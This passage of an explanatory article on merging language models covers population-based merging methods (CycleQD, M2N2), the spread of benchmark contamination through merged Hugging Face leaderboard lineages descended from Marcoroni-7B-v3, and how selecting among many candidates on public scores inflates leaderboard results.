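Lineages that had to merge with each other scored about as well as the unmerged ones for three generations, then fell from 0.65 to 0.27. The merges destroyed skills that both parents had, and by the end the lineages scored only 0.24 on skills they had already been taught. Lost diversity cannot explain the drop, because averaging models that have become alike should leave them roughly unchanged.

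Gilestro first suspected that conflicting answer formats caused the collapse, since two of the six datasets use different formats for two-way questions. He ran two more schedules, one with the conflicting pair in the first two generations and one with it in the last two. The populations that always merged collapsed under both schedules, and under the second they began to collapse in generation 4, before the conflicting pair was introduced. The timing of the collapse instead followed the number of generations. The cause could be the age of the adapters or the number of skills in them, but his schedules can't separate the two because both increase together.

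The adapter format may also contribute, because the exact average of two LoRA adapters generally doesn't fit into an adapter of the same size. A merged adapter that has to stay the same size therefore only approximates the average, and a lineage that merges in every generation adds a new error each time.

In every run, merging with an ancestor did much better than merging with another lineage. The ancestor lacks the three newest skills, but the lineage inherited everything else from it, so the two rarely differ in how they answer. Lineages that merged with an ancestor still finished well below those that never merged.

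Optional merging avoided the collapse because lineages gradually stopped merging. They rejected 44% of proposed merges in the first generation and all of them in the sixth. Their rejections had almost no relation to how many new skills the partner offered, with a correlation of −0.07 after Gilestro controlled for generation. A fixed rule to stop merging after generation 2 worked just as well, so the individual choices seem to have mattered little.

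Recombination helped early on. The lineages with optional merging started at 0.68, compared with 0.60 for those that never merged, but the lineages that never merged later overtook them. In theory, selection could turn such a lead into a lasting advantage, because lineages that combine skills sooner leave more descendants. Gilestro tested this by replacing the worst lineage after each generation with a copy of the best one. With this selection, the early lead was no larger and had disappeared by generation 5. The final scores were 0.804 without merging and 0.793 with optional merging, which scored lower in all three runs.

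Gilestro concludes that recombination made the population learn faster without raising the level it finally reached. The experiment was well suited to detecting faster learning but poorly suited to detecting a higher final level, because every lineage learned all six skills anyway and the unmerged ones matched a single model taught everything, a level that looks like the limit of one adapter. On Hugging Face, a lineage may never get the data behind another developer's fine-tune, so merging might raise the final level there, at least if the skill survives the merge. Gilestro also used only one base model, and all lineages practised old skills throughout, which removed forgetting, a problem that merging might have solved.

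### CycleQD: keeping the best model in each niche

One remedy for lost diversity is to stop ranking all models on a single list. *Agent Skill Acquisition for Large Language Models via CycleQD* (Kuroki, Nakamura and colleagues, 2024) adapts MAP-Elites, a method that divides the population into niches and keeps the best model in each.

The three skills are writing code, querying databases and operating a computer through typed commands. Each skill has its own archive, a grid of 15 × 15 cells. In the coding archive, a model's position depends on its database and operating-system scores, and each cell keeps only the best coder with roughly those scores. A model that is poor at databases can therefore stay in the archive if no other model in its cell writes better code. The other two archives work in the same way.

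Each generation then follows these steps:

1. Take the next archive in turn and draw two parents from it, favouring models that do well on all three skills.
2. Merge their task vectors in randomly chosen proportions.
3. Mutate the offspring.
4. Test it on all three skills and place it in any archive where its cell is empty or holds a worse model.

After 1,200 generations, the program merges the best model from each archive into one final model.

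The merging step changes little by itself. With the published settings, a parent's share is almost always within two or three percentage points of one half. Kuroki and colleagues also point out that repeated merging only ever finds linear combinations of the original experts, which is the triangle problem again. They rely on mutation to escape it. A matrix in the task vector can be written as a sum of simple patterns,

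τ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

where each σ is the strength of one pattern. The mutation changes these strengths at random, so that it varies what the model has learned instead of adding noise in every direction. The printed formula multiplies each strength by a number between 0 and 0.3, which would soon shrink the task vector to almost nothing, so the program presumably adds the rescaled patterns to the existing ones.

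The experts were three fine-tunes of Llama 3 8B:

| Model | Coding | Databases | Operating system | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three experts, each on its own skill | 70.4 | 42.4 | 30.4 | 47.7 |
| One model trained on all the data | 67.3 | 37.1 | 36.7 | 47.0 |
| Plain average of the experts | 72.9 | 24.7 | 42.6 | 46.7 |
| Searched proportions (NSGA-II) | 75.9 | 42.4 | 36.4 | 51.6 |
| CycleQD | 76.4 | 38.2 | 42.6 | 52.4 |

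NSGA-II is an evolutionary algorithm that treats the skills as separate objectives. Here it searched only for the best proportions for mixing the three experts and didn't merge the resulting models again. It came within 0.8 points of CycleQD, so most of CycleQD's improvement over plain averaging didn't require 1,200 generations of repeated merging.

Kuroki and colleagues also built the method up one part at a time:

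| Version | Average |
|---|---|
| Three separate runs of ordinary MAP-Elites, no mutation, parents drawn at random | 47.6 |
| Archives used in turn | 49.4 |
| The same, with random-noise mutation | 48.5 |
| The same, with pattern mutation instead | 51.7 |
| The same, with better models favoured as parents | 52.4 |

Pattern mutation added 2.3 points, more than any other part. This fits the argument that a population that only merges runs short of new variation, and the result for random noise suggests that the kind of variation matters too. But the paper gives no error bars, and the coding test has only about 200 problems. The last improvement in the table is one more coding problem solved and 1.5 points on the operating-system tasks.

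The comparison with joint training is better than most in earlier experiments because the jointly trained model produced sensible scores, but it is still unequal. CycleQD took about 410 GPU-hours, not counting the training of the experts, while joint training took about 200. Kuroki and colleagues also did not tune the joint model's data mixture, although they give the difficulty of doing so as a reason for their method.

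### M2N2: competition for test questions

CycleQD needs someone to decide in advance which skills define the niches. Abrantes, Lange and Tang (2025), in *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion*, let the test questions do this instead. Their algorithm, M2N2, treats each question as a limited supply of food. If a question is worth c points in total, the models that answer it correctly share those points. With s = 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the fitness of model θ is

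f(θ) = Σⱼ cⱼ × s(xⱼ, θ) / (zⱼ + ε)

where zⱼ is the number of models in the population that answer question xⱼ correctly and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

Suppose each question is worth one point, split equally among the models in a population of 15 that answer it correctly. A model that answers 60 questions which every other model also gets right earns 60/15 = 4 points. Another model answers only ten questions, but shares them with just one other model, so it earns 10/2 = 5 points and ranks higher. Ranking by ordinary average would eliminate the second model, but splitting the points keeps it until enough other models have learned to answer the same questions.

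The choice of partners follows the same idea. M2N2 draws the first parent A according to fitness, then scores each possible partner B by

g(A, B) = Σⱼ cⱼ / (zⱼ + ε) × max(s(xⱼ, B) − s(xⱼ, A), 0)

B gets credit only for questions that A fails, and more credit if few models can answer them. Abrantes and colleagues call this attraction. Unlike kinship, which is used to find a partner with different weights, attraction is used to find one with different correct answers, which are closer to what a merge is supposed to combine.

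The merge cuts the list of weights at a random point. Before the cut, the offspring blends its parents in one proportion, and after the cut it blends them in the reverse proportion. At the extreme, the offspring takes everything before the cut from one parent and everything after it from the other, as in genetic crossover. Further generations add more cuts. The offspring joins the population if it beats the worst member.

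Abrantes and colleagues compared M2N2 with a plain genetic algorithm, which has no competition for questions, on small image classifiers that started from random weights. They ran the plain algorithm with and without merging. The version with merging led for roughly the first 12,000 steps but settled at a lower accuracy than the version without it. Its population had become too uniform for further merges to help. M2N2 kept a more varied population and finished with accuracy well above both. When the competition was weakened or the population was made smaller, M2N2 also improved faster at first but ended with lower accuracy.

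They then merged WizardMath with AgentEvol, a model trained to carry out tasks such as shopping on a website. Each method had 1,000 evaluations and three independent runs. They left out random mutation because it doesn't work well on large models.

| Model or method | Maths | Web shopping | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| WizardMath (parent) | 74.2 | 0.0 | 37.1 |
| AgentEvol (parent) | 6.3 | 88.9 | 47.6 |
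| M2N2 | 40.2 | 86.8 | 63.5 |
| M2N2 without attraction | 40.3 | 85.8 | 63.0 |
| M2N2 without the cut | 34.3 | 88.0 | 61.2 |
| Plain genetic algorithm | 32.2 | 87.9 | 60.1 |
| MAP-Elites | 36.7 | 83.6 | 60.1 |
| CMA-ES, one proportion per layer | 47.2 | 50.9 | 49.1 |

The plain genetic algorithm's population collapsed onto a single solution here as well. Removing the cut lowered M2N2's score by 2.3 points, while removing attraction lowered it by only 0.45. The second drop is smaller than the variation between runs, so the language model results give little support to the claim that attraction plays a crucial role. Attraction did clearly help when the image classifiers started from pretrained parents. M2N2 without attraction still beat the plain algorithm by three points, and most of that gap is probably due to competition.

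Even the best merge lost almost half of WizardMath's maths ability. Sending each question to the right parent model would have averaged 81.6. A varied population gives selection more options, but it can't combine two skills in one set of weights if the merge operator damages one of them.

Preserving too much difference can also be a problem, because parents have to remain compatible. Kuroki and colleagues used CycleQD to merge six pairs of image-segmentation models and found that the more similar pairs kept more of their parents' performance, with a correlation of 0.83. But there were only six pairs, and the three worst all included the same leaf-detection model. Abrantes and colleagues suspect that populations which evolve by merging stay compatible without intervention, since a model that can't merge successfully leaves no offspring. They haven't tested this. Gilestro's lineages became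 incompatible within six generations, though in that experiment he merged them regardless of how good the offspring were.

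## How test contamination spread through merged lineages

Merging passes on what the parent models have learned, and some popular parents had learned parts of the test. A model is contaminated if its training data contains benchmark questions or close copies of them. Its score then partly measures memory. In *flagged udkai/Garrulus (academic purposes)*, a thread on the leaderboard's forum, a maintainer gave an example of a close copy, where a test question containing "Is the answer 3" appears in training data as "Is the answer three". People who chose parents by leaderboard rank could spread contamination without knowing it.

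### The Marcoroni-7B-v3 case

In December 2023 a model called Marcoroni-7B-v3 led the leaderboard's 7-billion-parameter class with an average of 72.5. Its uploaders had made it by applying DPO to a merged model, MetaMath-Cybertron-Starling. In *[FLAG] AIDC-ai-business/Marcoroni-7B-v3*, users asked Hugging Face to flag the model's scores as unreliable. One regular tester pointed out that the extra training had raised its TruthfulQA score by five points, and could not see how this was possible without TruthfulQA data.

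The uploaders replied that they had used parts of three public datasets, removed possible duplicates and added nothing else. Two of those datasets, Nectar and a version of UltraFeedback, contain TruthfulQA prompts, as users reported in *Potential data contamination with regards to ultrafeedback-binarized and Nectar datasets*. Some weeks earlier, natolambert had warned Hugging Face about UltraFeedback in *UltraFeedback contamination with TruthfulQA*. A maintainer asked for a list of affected models and later closed that thread for inactivity.

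The datasets that Marcoroni's makers said they used contain test prompts. Nobody established whether those prompts were in the parts the makers used, or whether the model had memorised any answers. The tester also suggested an innocent explanation, that fine-tuning a merge might make the model rely less on what its base model had absorbed, including the popular misconceptions that TruthfulQA asks about.

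MetaMath-Cybertron-Starling was also suspected of having seen GSM8K questions because it descends from version 2 of a model called Cybertron. Hugging Face had flagged version 3 of Cybertron, but not version 2.

Hugging Face never flagged Marcoroni-7B-v3. The model disappeared from the site while the request was open, and a maintainer labelled its results "deleted" and closed the thread.

People had already merged it many times. rishiraj, in *The Unintended Consequences of Model Merging in the AI Landscape*, complained that its descendants still filled the leaderboard and buried honest work. The thread dates from about January 2024. It is number 544 on the forum, and a list that Hugging Face displayed in August 2024 puts thread 472 eight months earlier and thread 570 seven months earlier. Some of the comments discuss Beagle14-7B, which came out on 15 January according to *Beagle14 7B* (2024),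 a hosting company's page. One participant traced this line of descent:

| Model | Made from | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Marcoro14-7B-slerp | Marcoroni-7B-v3 and Mistral-7B-Merge-14-v0.1 | Merge |
| distilabeled-Marcoro14-7B-slerp | Marcoro14-7B-slerp | DPO fine-tune |
| Beagle14-7B | distilabeled-Marcoro14-7B-slerp and UNA-TheBeagle-7b-v1 | Merge |
| NeuralBeagle14-7B | Beagle14-7B | DPO fine-tune |

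The models' description pages support this family tree. Maxime Labonne made both merges under the name mlabonne. *Marcoro14-7B-slerp* lists Marcoroni-7B-v3 and Mistral-7B-Merge-14-v0.1 as its parents, and *Beagle14-7B* (mlabonne, 2024) lists the parents of the later merge. The participant went further and called Beagle14-7B and NeuralBeagle14-7B "definitely contaminated". That claim would require Marcoroni to have memorised test answers, and those answers to have survived two merges and two rounds of fine-tuning.

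Marcoro14's other parent, Mistral-7B-Merge-14-v0.1, was also under suspicion. It was partly made from trinity-v1, which Hugging Face flagged for possible TruthfulQA contamination. One of trinity-v1's parents was LeoScorpius-7B-Chat-DPO, whose maker had merged Marcoroni-7B-v3 with Marcoroni's own parent and trained the result on Nectar. Marcoroni was therefore both a parent of Marcoro14 and an ancestor of its other parent. The makers of Mistral-7B-Merge-14-v0.1 had posted a warning about some of its ingredients on 19 December 2023, ten days before the release date given for Marcoro14 in *Marcoro14 7B slerp* (2023).

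The maker of another flagged model said that UNA-TheBeagle descended from a model trained on GSM8K. UNA-TheBeagle's author, fblgit, disputed this, saying that UNA-TheBeagle came from an older version without that problem and did not score especially well on GSM8K.

In rishiraj's thread, Labonne wrote that Hugging Face should flag all these models, including his own, and that he was rebuilding his merges from healthier parents. The maintainers called it a metadata problem. They could require a description page and a licence, but they had no good way to make uploaders declare a model's parents or training data. They also had to check every reported model individually, and they didn't usually flag models that were no longer on the site.

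### Whether the merges had improved anyway

Several participants defended the merges. fblgit argued that training on some GSM8K questions could not add two points on ARC, and that users could tell the top models had improved. Labonne also thought the current merges seemed to perform better than the uncontaminated models. In the thread on Nectar and UltraFeedback, one user preferred the flagged go-bruins-v2.1.1 to every other 7-billion-parameter model they had tried, particularly for humour and understanding emotions. Another said it told better fantasy stories than models with 20 billion parameters.

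The tester who had questioned Marcoroni's score agreed that merges had fewer blind spots than their parents. But he put go-bruins's true average at around 66 instead of 75, and found that such merges often lost some of their parents' ability in code and logic. The tester kept his questions private so that no one could train on them, and his findings are personal impressions. But they show why contamination was hard to notice in use, since a merge could be better than its parents and still have a score several points too high.

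### Leaked answers as hitchhikers

In biology, a useless gene variant can spread because it sits close to a useful one on the same chromosome, and offspring tend to inherit both. This is called hitchhiking. Leaked test answers can spread the same way, because a model stores them in the same weights as its real improvements, and anyone who merges it for the improvements gets both. Unlike a hitchhiking gene variant, leaked answers are also favoured directly by selection, because they raise the leaderboard scores people use to choose which models to merge, even though they don't make a model better.

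Crossover limits hitchhiking by sometimes separating neighbouring genes, after which the useful one can spread alone. Averaging never separates them. If a parent's task vector contains a useful part x and a leaked part y, and its partner has neither, the offspring gets

½x + ½y

and the proportion between them stays the same. DARE and TIES could drop one part and keep more of the other. But an offspring that had lost the leaked answers would score lower than a sibling that had kept them, so anyone selecting by leaderboard score would tend to discard it.

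Models descended from Marcoroni held top positions for months. The first three entries below come from *cookinai/CatMacaroni-Slerp*, *NeuralMarcoro14-7B* (mlabonne, 2024) and *Marcoroni 7b DPO Merge* (nfaheem, 2024). The last entry is the model whose family tree Hu and colleagues reconstructed.

| Date | Model | Claimed position | Link to Marcoroni-7B-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 December 2023 | CatMacaroni-Slerp | First among 7B models | Offspring |
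| 8 January 2024 | NeuralMarcoro14-7B | First among 7B models | Fine-tune of Marcoro14-7B-slerp |
| 15 January 2024 | Marcoroni-7b-DPO-Merge | First among models of around 13B | Used a copy of it as the base |
| 8 April 2024 | YamshadowExperiment28-7B | First among 7B models | Distant descendant |

Deleting the original Marcoroni-7B-v3 did not remove it from the pool of models available for merging, because other people had copies. According to *Marcoroni 7b DPO Merge* (2024), the January merge used TIES and named one of these copies as its base model. The merged model therefore kept Marcoroni's full weight wherever no change survived trimming.

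### How much of an ancestor remains

With equal averaging, an offspring's share of an ancestor's task vector is the mean of its parents' shares:

share = (a + b) / 2

If every new partner is clean, b is 0 and the share halves each time, so after k merges it is 1/2ᵏ. If both parents carry the same share, nothing is lost:

| Merges since the contaminated ancestor | Clean partner every time | After the first merge, a partner with an equal share |
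|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 50% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 50% |

If both merges in the Beagle line were equal blends, Marcoroni contributed half of Marcoro14 directly and a quarter of Beagle14, plus a little through trinity-v1. The two rounds of fine-tuning added changes but did not reduce that share.

Merging at random doesn't change the average share in a population, but it spreads that share over more models. Suppose that one model in ten is contaminated, and that each generation consists entirely of merges between random, unrelated pairs. After g generations, the proportion of models with a contaminated ancestor is

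1 − 0.9^(2ᵍ)

The share of models with any contamination rises from 10% to 19%, 34%, 57% and 81% over four generations of merging, while the average contaminated share per model stays at 10%. With fine-tuning alone and no selection, one model in ten would still be fully contaminated and the rest would have no contamination.

Selection then raises the average share. Marcoroni's unexplained gain of five points on TruthfulQA added 0.83 points to its average over six tests. If the gain shrinks in proportion to the share, an offspring with a 50% share keeps 0.42 points of that, and one with a 25% share keeps 0.21. The difference is small, but hobbyists were releasing new versions to gain a fraction of a point. Choosing the higher scorer would slightly favour crosses between two contaminated relatives over crosses with a clean partner.

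By January 2024, there were few uncontaminated high-ranking models to merge with. MichaelKarpe, in *[FLAG] Garrulus and Turdus based models*, reported that every 7-billion-parameter model ranked above NeuralBeagle14-7B appeared to be contaminated. AutoMerger drew its parents at random from the top 20, as kosti described. If 15 of those 20 had a contaminated ancestor, the probability of drawing two clean parents would be (5/20) × (4/19), or about 5%.

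### How clean lineages became contaminated

Fine-tuning also passes on contamination. *distilabeled Marcoro14 7B slerp* reports that Argilla, the company that made the model, removed GSM8K training problems from its fine-tuning data. This kept Argilla's training from adding those problems but could not remove anything the parent had already learned. With fine-tuning alone, contamination stays within the contaminated model's descendants.

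Merging can carry test contamination into a lineage that began without it. For example, rishiraj made CatPPT, whose development the regular tester described as entirely by the book. Another user then merged it with Marcoroni-7B-v3 to produce CatMacaroni-Slerp. That model and its descendants inherited any test data Marcoroni had memorised, although rishiraj had no part in the merge and later campaigned against contaminated merges.

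Shared datasets can contaminate unrelated lineages without any exchange of weights. Two developers who separately train on Nectar expose their models to the same TruthfulQA prompts. This kind of contamination is easier to prevent, because someone can remove the prompts from the dataset. Users first listed SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct among the contaminated models because of UltraFeedback, then noted that its makers had used a version without the TruthfulQA prompts. Merged models can't be cleaned in the same way, because nobody knows which weights hold the leaked answers.

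Contamination can also start in a base model, in which case all its descendants may inherit it. In *[FLAG] fblgit/una-xaberius-34b-v1beta*, Hugging Face flagged a fine-tune for GSM8K contamination. Its author said the training method had added no data, and posted test results to show that the problem came from the parent and from its base model, Yi-34B. Some users wanted the flag removed unless Hugging Face flagged all models based on Yi-34B. Others thought an inflated score needed a warning whatever the cause. If the leak was in the base model, merging two of its fine-tunes would not dilute it, because both would have inherited it.

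### Do memorised answers survive a merge?

The arithmetic describes weights, so a quarter of a task vector doesn't necessarily hold a quarter of the memorised answers. Zaman and colleagues (2023), in *Fuse to Forget*, studied a related problem using shortcuts, superficial cues in training data that give away the right answer. They mixed, in varying proportions, the weights of a model that had learned a shortcut with those of one that had not. When the mix was roughly equal, the merged model had forgotten the shortcut but could still do the task, an ability both parents shared.

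They then trained two models that shared one shortcut and each had one of their own. Merging preserved the shared shortcut, with a small drop in accuracy, and tended to remove the others. Merging more parents increased this forgetting. *Forgetting of task-specific knowledge in model merging-based continual learning* (2025) reports that in image models, merging similarly preserves knowledge the parents share but can disrupt unshared knowledge.

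If leaked answers behave like shortcuts, merging a contaminated model with a clean one should remove much of the unfair advantage, while merging two models with the same leak should preserve it. Many merges on the leaderboard combined parents with the same leak, because people merged relatives of Marcoroni with each other and because separate fine-tunes used the same prompts from Nectar and UltraFeedback.

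Memorised training examples seem to follow the same rule. In experiments by Horoi and colleagues, the examples lost in merging were disproportionately the hard ones that the parent models had memorised. But those parents had trained on different tasks and had no memorised examples in common, so the experiment resembles merging a contaminated model with clean ones.

The closest thing to a test with real benchmark questions came from the community. The model page *UDKai_Garrulus* describes a fine-tune of NeuralMarcoro14-7B that was deliberately trained on slightly altered Winogrande questions for research. Its author then released Turdus, a less contaminated version. Other people used both models in merges, and Hugging Face flagged the merges that MichaelKarpe reported. Marcoroni-7b-DPO-Merge, which had Turdus as a parent, scored 85.24 on Winogrande, and another model maker cited that score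 as a sign of contamination. The contamination may well have survived the merge, but measuring how much of the score it explains would require an otherwise identical merge with a clean version of Turdus.

Garrulus also scored above 73 on ARC, which its author credited to the Winogrande training. The maintainers considered improvement on an unrelated test to be transfer learning, not contamination. By that rule, the same training data could make one score invalid and another legitimate, which weakens fblgit's argument that gains on ARC proved the models were sound.

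The regular tester proposed a more pessimistic theory in *Discussion thread*. He argued that almost every fine-tune has a little accidental contamination and that merging adds it up, so two parents with 1.5 undeserved points each produce a merged model with nearly 3. He estimated that repeated merging and fine-tuning inflated scores by 5 to 8 points. Plain averaging doesn't add up contamination if its effects shrink in proportion to each parent's weight in the merge. Each parent's 1.5 points would fall to 0.75, for a total of 1.5. The total approaches 3 only if the parents have memorised different questions and the merged model can still answer them after averaging halves each parent's changes, or if the merge uses an operator that keeps both sets of changes at full strength.

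A controlled experiment could test whether merged models inherit contamination from their parents. Researchers could train one parent on half the questions in a benchmark, merge it with a clean model, and measure how much more accurate the merged model is on that half than on the unseen half. Repeating the merge with a second parent trained on the same half would show whether contamination survives better when both parents share it.

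### Detecting and flagging contaminated models

Hugging Face's main evidence came from a detection program that compares the probabilities a suspect model and a reference model assign to the text of test questions. The leaderboard had not saved those probabilities, so checking every existing entry would have meant rerunning the models. Hugging Face instead tested the models that users reported.

The contamination results depended heavily on the set-up. Hugging Face measured 0.96 for trinity-v1 on TruthfulQA, but one user tried all day to reproduce this and could not get above 0.75. Another, using Mistral-7B as the reference, got 0.35 on TruthfulQA and 0.95 on GSM8K, and found similarly high GSM8K readings in almost every Mistral fine-tune. With Llama-7B as the reference, the original Mistral-7B had a GSM8K reading of 0.91.

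The meaning of the number also caused confusion. The program labels its result "result < 0.1, %", which suggests the percentage of test questions that fall below a threshold, but a maintainer described the result for una-xaberius as a 99% chance of contamination.

When contamination is rare, even an accurate test can wrongly flag many clean models. One participant pointed out that researchers had evaluated the underlying method on equal numbers of contaminated and clean examples. Suppose that 10% of models are contaminated, and that a test catches 90% of them but flags 10% of the clean ones. Out of 1,000 models, it would flag 90 contaminated and 90 clean, so half of the flagged models would be clean.

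Tracing a model's ancestry doesn't depend on the detector, but it needs reliable records. In *[FLAG] CultriX/MistralTrix-v1*, a user traced MistralTrix-v1 back through five other models to Nectar. However, that chain includes quantum-dpo-v0.1, while the merge behind MistralTrix used quantum-v0.01. Hugging Face had flagged both parents of that merge, but the flags linked to a discussion that no longer explained why. A maintainer suspected that the link was wrong or that a comment had been edited. Hugging Face did not flag MistralTrix while it investigated.

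Enforcement was also uneven. In *flag model*, Habib records a change to the leaderboard's code that shows a merge of Marcoroni-7B-v3 and go-bruins on the list of flagged models, although Marcoroni itself was never flagged. By June 2024 the procedure was more settled. According to a maintainer in *FLAG* (2024), model authors usually had a week to answer an ambiguous accusation, and Hugging Face acted faster in clear cases.

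New questions offer a way to measure inflation without knowing anything about a model's ancestry or training data. *Benchmark Inflation* describes Retro-TruthfulQA, a set of questions written after the original and checked to be statistically indistinguishable from it. The estimate is then

inflation = score on the public questions − score on the new questions

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) compared models' scores on GSM8K with their scores on GSM1k, a new set of similar problems. Mistral's models were among those that did worse on the new problems. All the Marcoroni merges descend from Mistral-7B, so part of the inflation in their GSM8K scores may predate the fine-tunes that users accused of contamination.

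## How selection on a public score overstates ability

A merge can be weaker than its leaderboard score suggests even if no model in its ancestry was trained on leaked test data. The benchmarks may happen to contain questions it answers well. People may have selected its ancestors on the same questions so many times that the lineage has adapted to them. Or it may have learned something real that helps only in the test's format, such as ending an answer the way the marking program requires. New questions in the same format would remove the gains from luck and adaptation, but a format-specific gain would disappear only when the format changed.

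### The best of a thousand equal models

Luck in this sense doesn't go away if someone runs the test again, because the same model gives much the same answers to the same questions. A benchmark is a sample of all the questions of its kind, and a particular sample suits some models better than others. If a model would get a fraction p of all such questions right, its score on n of them has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For the leaderboard's average over six benchmarks, each with n_b questions, this becomes

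SE = (1/6) × √(Σ p(1 − p)/n_b)

| Benchmark | Questions | Share of the chance variation in the average |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 32% |
| ARC | 1,172 | 22% |
| Winogrande | 1,267 | 21% |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 20% |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 3% |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 2% |

If p is 75% on every test, the standard error of the average is 0.44 points. The four short tests account for about 95% of the variance, so MMLU's 14,000 questions do little to reduce it. The true standard error is slightly lower because TruthfulQA gives partial credit, so its scores vary less than the formula assumes.

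Now suppose that 1,000 models are equally able and that luck affects each model's score independently. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the top model would look about 1.4 points better than it is.

### Related models share their luck

Models on the leaderboard all answered the same questions, and many descended from the same base model. If a benchmark happens to include many facts that Mistral-7B knows, all of Mistral-7B's descendants score well together. That lifts the whole family but doesn't help one member beat another. If ρ is the correlation between two models' chance errors, the expected excess of the best of N equally able models is

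excess = m_N × SE × √(1 − ρ)

where m_N is the expected highest of N standard normal draws, 3.24 for N = 1,000.

Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, estimated ρ from the answers of 395 models to all 28,659 questions. They picked out twelve families, each a named series from one developer on one base model, most of them by hobbyists. The average correlation within a family ranged from 0.66 to 0.86, with a median of 0.71. The most similar pairs of models reached 0.985. Those values give the following excess, in points:

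| Equally able models tried | Independent luck | ρ = 0.71 | ρ = 0.985 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.68 | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 1.11 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| 1,000 | 1.44 | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| 10,000 | 1.71 | 0.92 | 0.21 |

The correlation between related models' average scores is lower than their frequent agreement on answers suggests. In one family that Yang and Chen trained and tested on MMLU and GSM8K, the correlation across all questions pooled together was 0.90, but the correlation between average scores was only 0.46. The pooled figure mostly reflects MMLU, which has far more questions and on which the models nearly always agreed. Chance variation in the average comes mostly from GSM8K, where they agreed much less. But when Yang and Chen resampled whole MMLU subjects instead of single questions, the correlation between average scores rose to 0.92.

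Real models also differ in ability, so luck accounts for less of the top model's lead. At ρ = 0.71, each model's own luck has a standard deviation of 0.24 points. If true ability has a standard deviation of 0.5 points across 1,000 models, the winner's score is 0.34 points too high on average. If the standard deviation of ability is only 0.1 points, the winner's score is 0.72 points too high, nearly as much as if all the models were equally able.

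The leading 7-billion-parameter merges were probably closer to the second case. YamshadowExperiment28-7B and the last few merges before it scored between 76.58 and 76.86, so luck could easily have decided their order. But luck can't explain the whole rise in the top 7B score, from Marcoroni-7B-v3's 72.5 in December 2023 to 76.86 in April 2024. Choosing the luckiest of 1,000 independent models accounts for at most a third of those 4.4 points. The rest must come from real improvement, leaked answers or adaptation over many generations.

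Yang and Chen also checked 394 pairs of neighbours in the ranking. In 391 of them, the higher model's lead was not statistically significant, even without any allowance for selection. This is partly because the list is crowded, with 395 models, and models many places apart may well differ. The first-placed model's lead was significant, and would remain so if its makers had privately tried up to 17 versions with correlations of at least 0.56 between them, or up to 8 with a stricter allowance for uncertainty in the estimates. The third-placed model's lead would stop being significant with three versions, and three merges of 7-billion-parameter models take only about half an hour.

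### The same effect among commercial developers

Companies also pick the best of many tries. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare the answers of two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site let some companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025.

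To test how much a second submission could raise a model's best score, the researchers submitted the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the gap is ordinary noise, but a company could have published the higher score. Two different versions of a larger Aya model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Some of that gap may be a real difference in quality, in which case choosing the higher scorer was partly good judgement.

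The size of the effect with many versions is less clear. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but they report a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. More versions should give a larger gain, so at least one figure is wrong. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which makes the Aya models and competes with the companies they criticise. In Yang and Chen's calculations, 27 related versions need the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how similar the 27 are.

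### Breeding from luck

A company that wants 27 versions of a model has to train them, whereas merging and Hugging Face's free testing made it much cheaper for hobbyists to try many candidates. The larger number of candidates alone matters less than one might expect, because going from 10 to 1,000 only doubles the amount by which the top score overstates ability. Related candidates also share most of the chance error in their scores, so once a population has converged, another thousand near-copies add almost nothing to the overstatement.

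Merging the top-scoring models to make new ones can overstate ability more than selection alone. A model's lucky answers come from its weights, so its offspring can inherit them, and luck can build up over the generations. The same can happen in a recipe search that always uses the same sample of questions.

Take a breeder who makes ten merges of the same two parents with different settings, keeps the highest scorer and uses it as a parent in the next round. Suppose the merges are so similar (ρ = 0.95) that each one's own luck has a standard deviation of only 0.1 points. The best of ten then gains about 0.15 points from luck. How much builds up over ten generations depends on the partner:

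| Method | Merges tried | Undeserved points |
|---|---|---|
| All merges made from the original parents, best one kept | 100 | 0.25 |
| Ten generations, ordinary partner each time | 100 | 0.3 |
| Ten generations, equally lucky partner each time | 100 | 1.5 |

Merging with an ordinary partner halves the inherited luck in each generation, so the total luck levels off at twice one generation's gain. A partner from the top of the same leaderboard has been through the same selection, so its score may include just as much luck. The table assumes that luck is passed on in proportion to the weights and that siblings keep varying as much as before. Community lineages lost variety as they converged, so 1.5 points is closer to an upper limit than an estimate.

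A lineage of fine-tunes can also accumulate luck, and it doesn't lose half of it by merging with another model. But each attempt takes a training run, and a fine-tune can't acquire another lineage's lucky answers. Merging lets someone with a laptop make many attempts without training and combine lucky answers from different lineages, although every candidate still has to be tested. Yang and Chen's method doesn't protect against this, because it assumes that developers choose their candidates before they see any scores.

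### Repeated testing and the Ladder

Statisticians call a process adaptive when each new candidate depends on the scores of earlier ones. A simple trick shows how much this can distort a score. Winogrande has 1,267 questions with two possible answers each. Someone who knows none of the answers fills in 100 answer sheets at random. The scores cluster around 50%, and the best is about 53.5%. The person then reverses every answer on the sheets that scored below 50% and answers each question by majority vote over all 100 sheets. The result scores about 59% on the test, yet would score 50% on any new set of questions. For k sheets and n questions, as long as k is much smaller than n, the score is roughly

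½ + 0.32 × √(k/n)

Each sheet matches the correct answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these advantages. Merging high scorers could unintentionally have a similar effect if the merged weights keep each parent's advantage on these particular questions, but nobody has measured whether they do.

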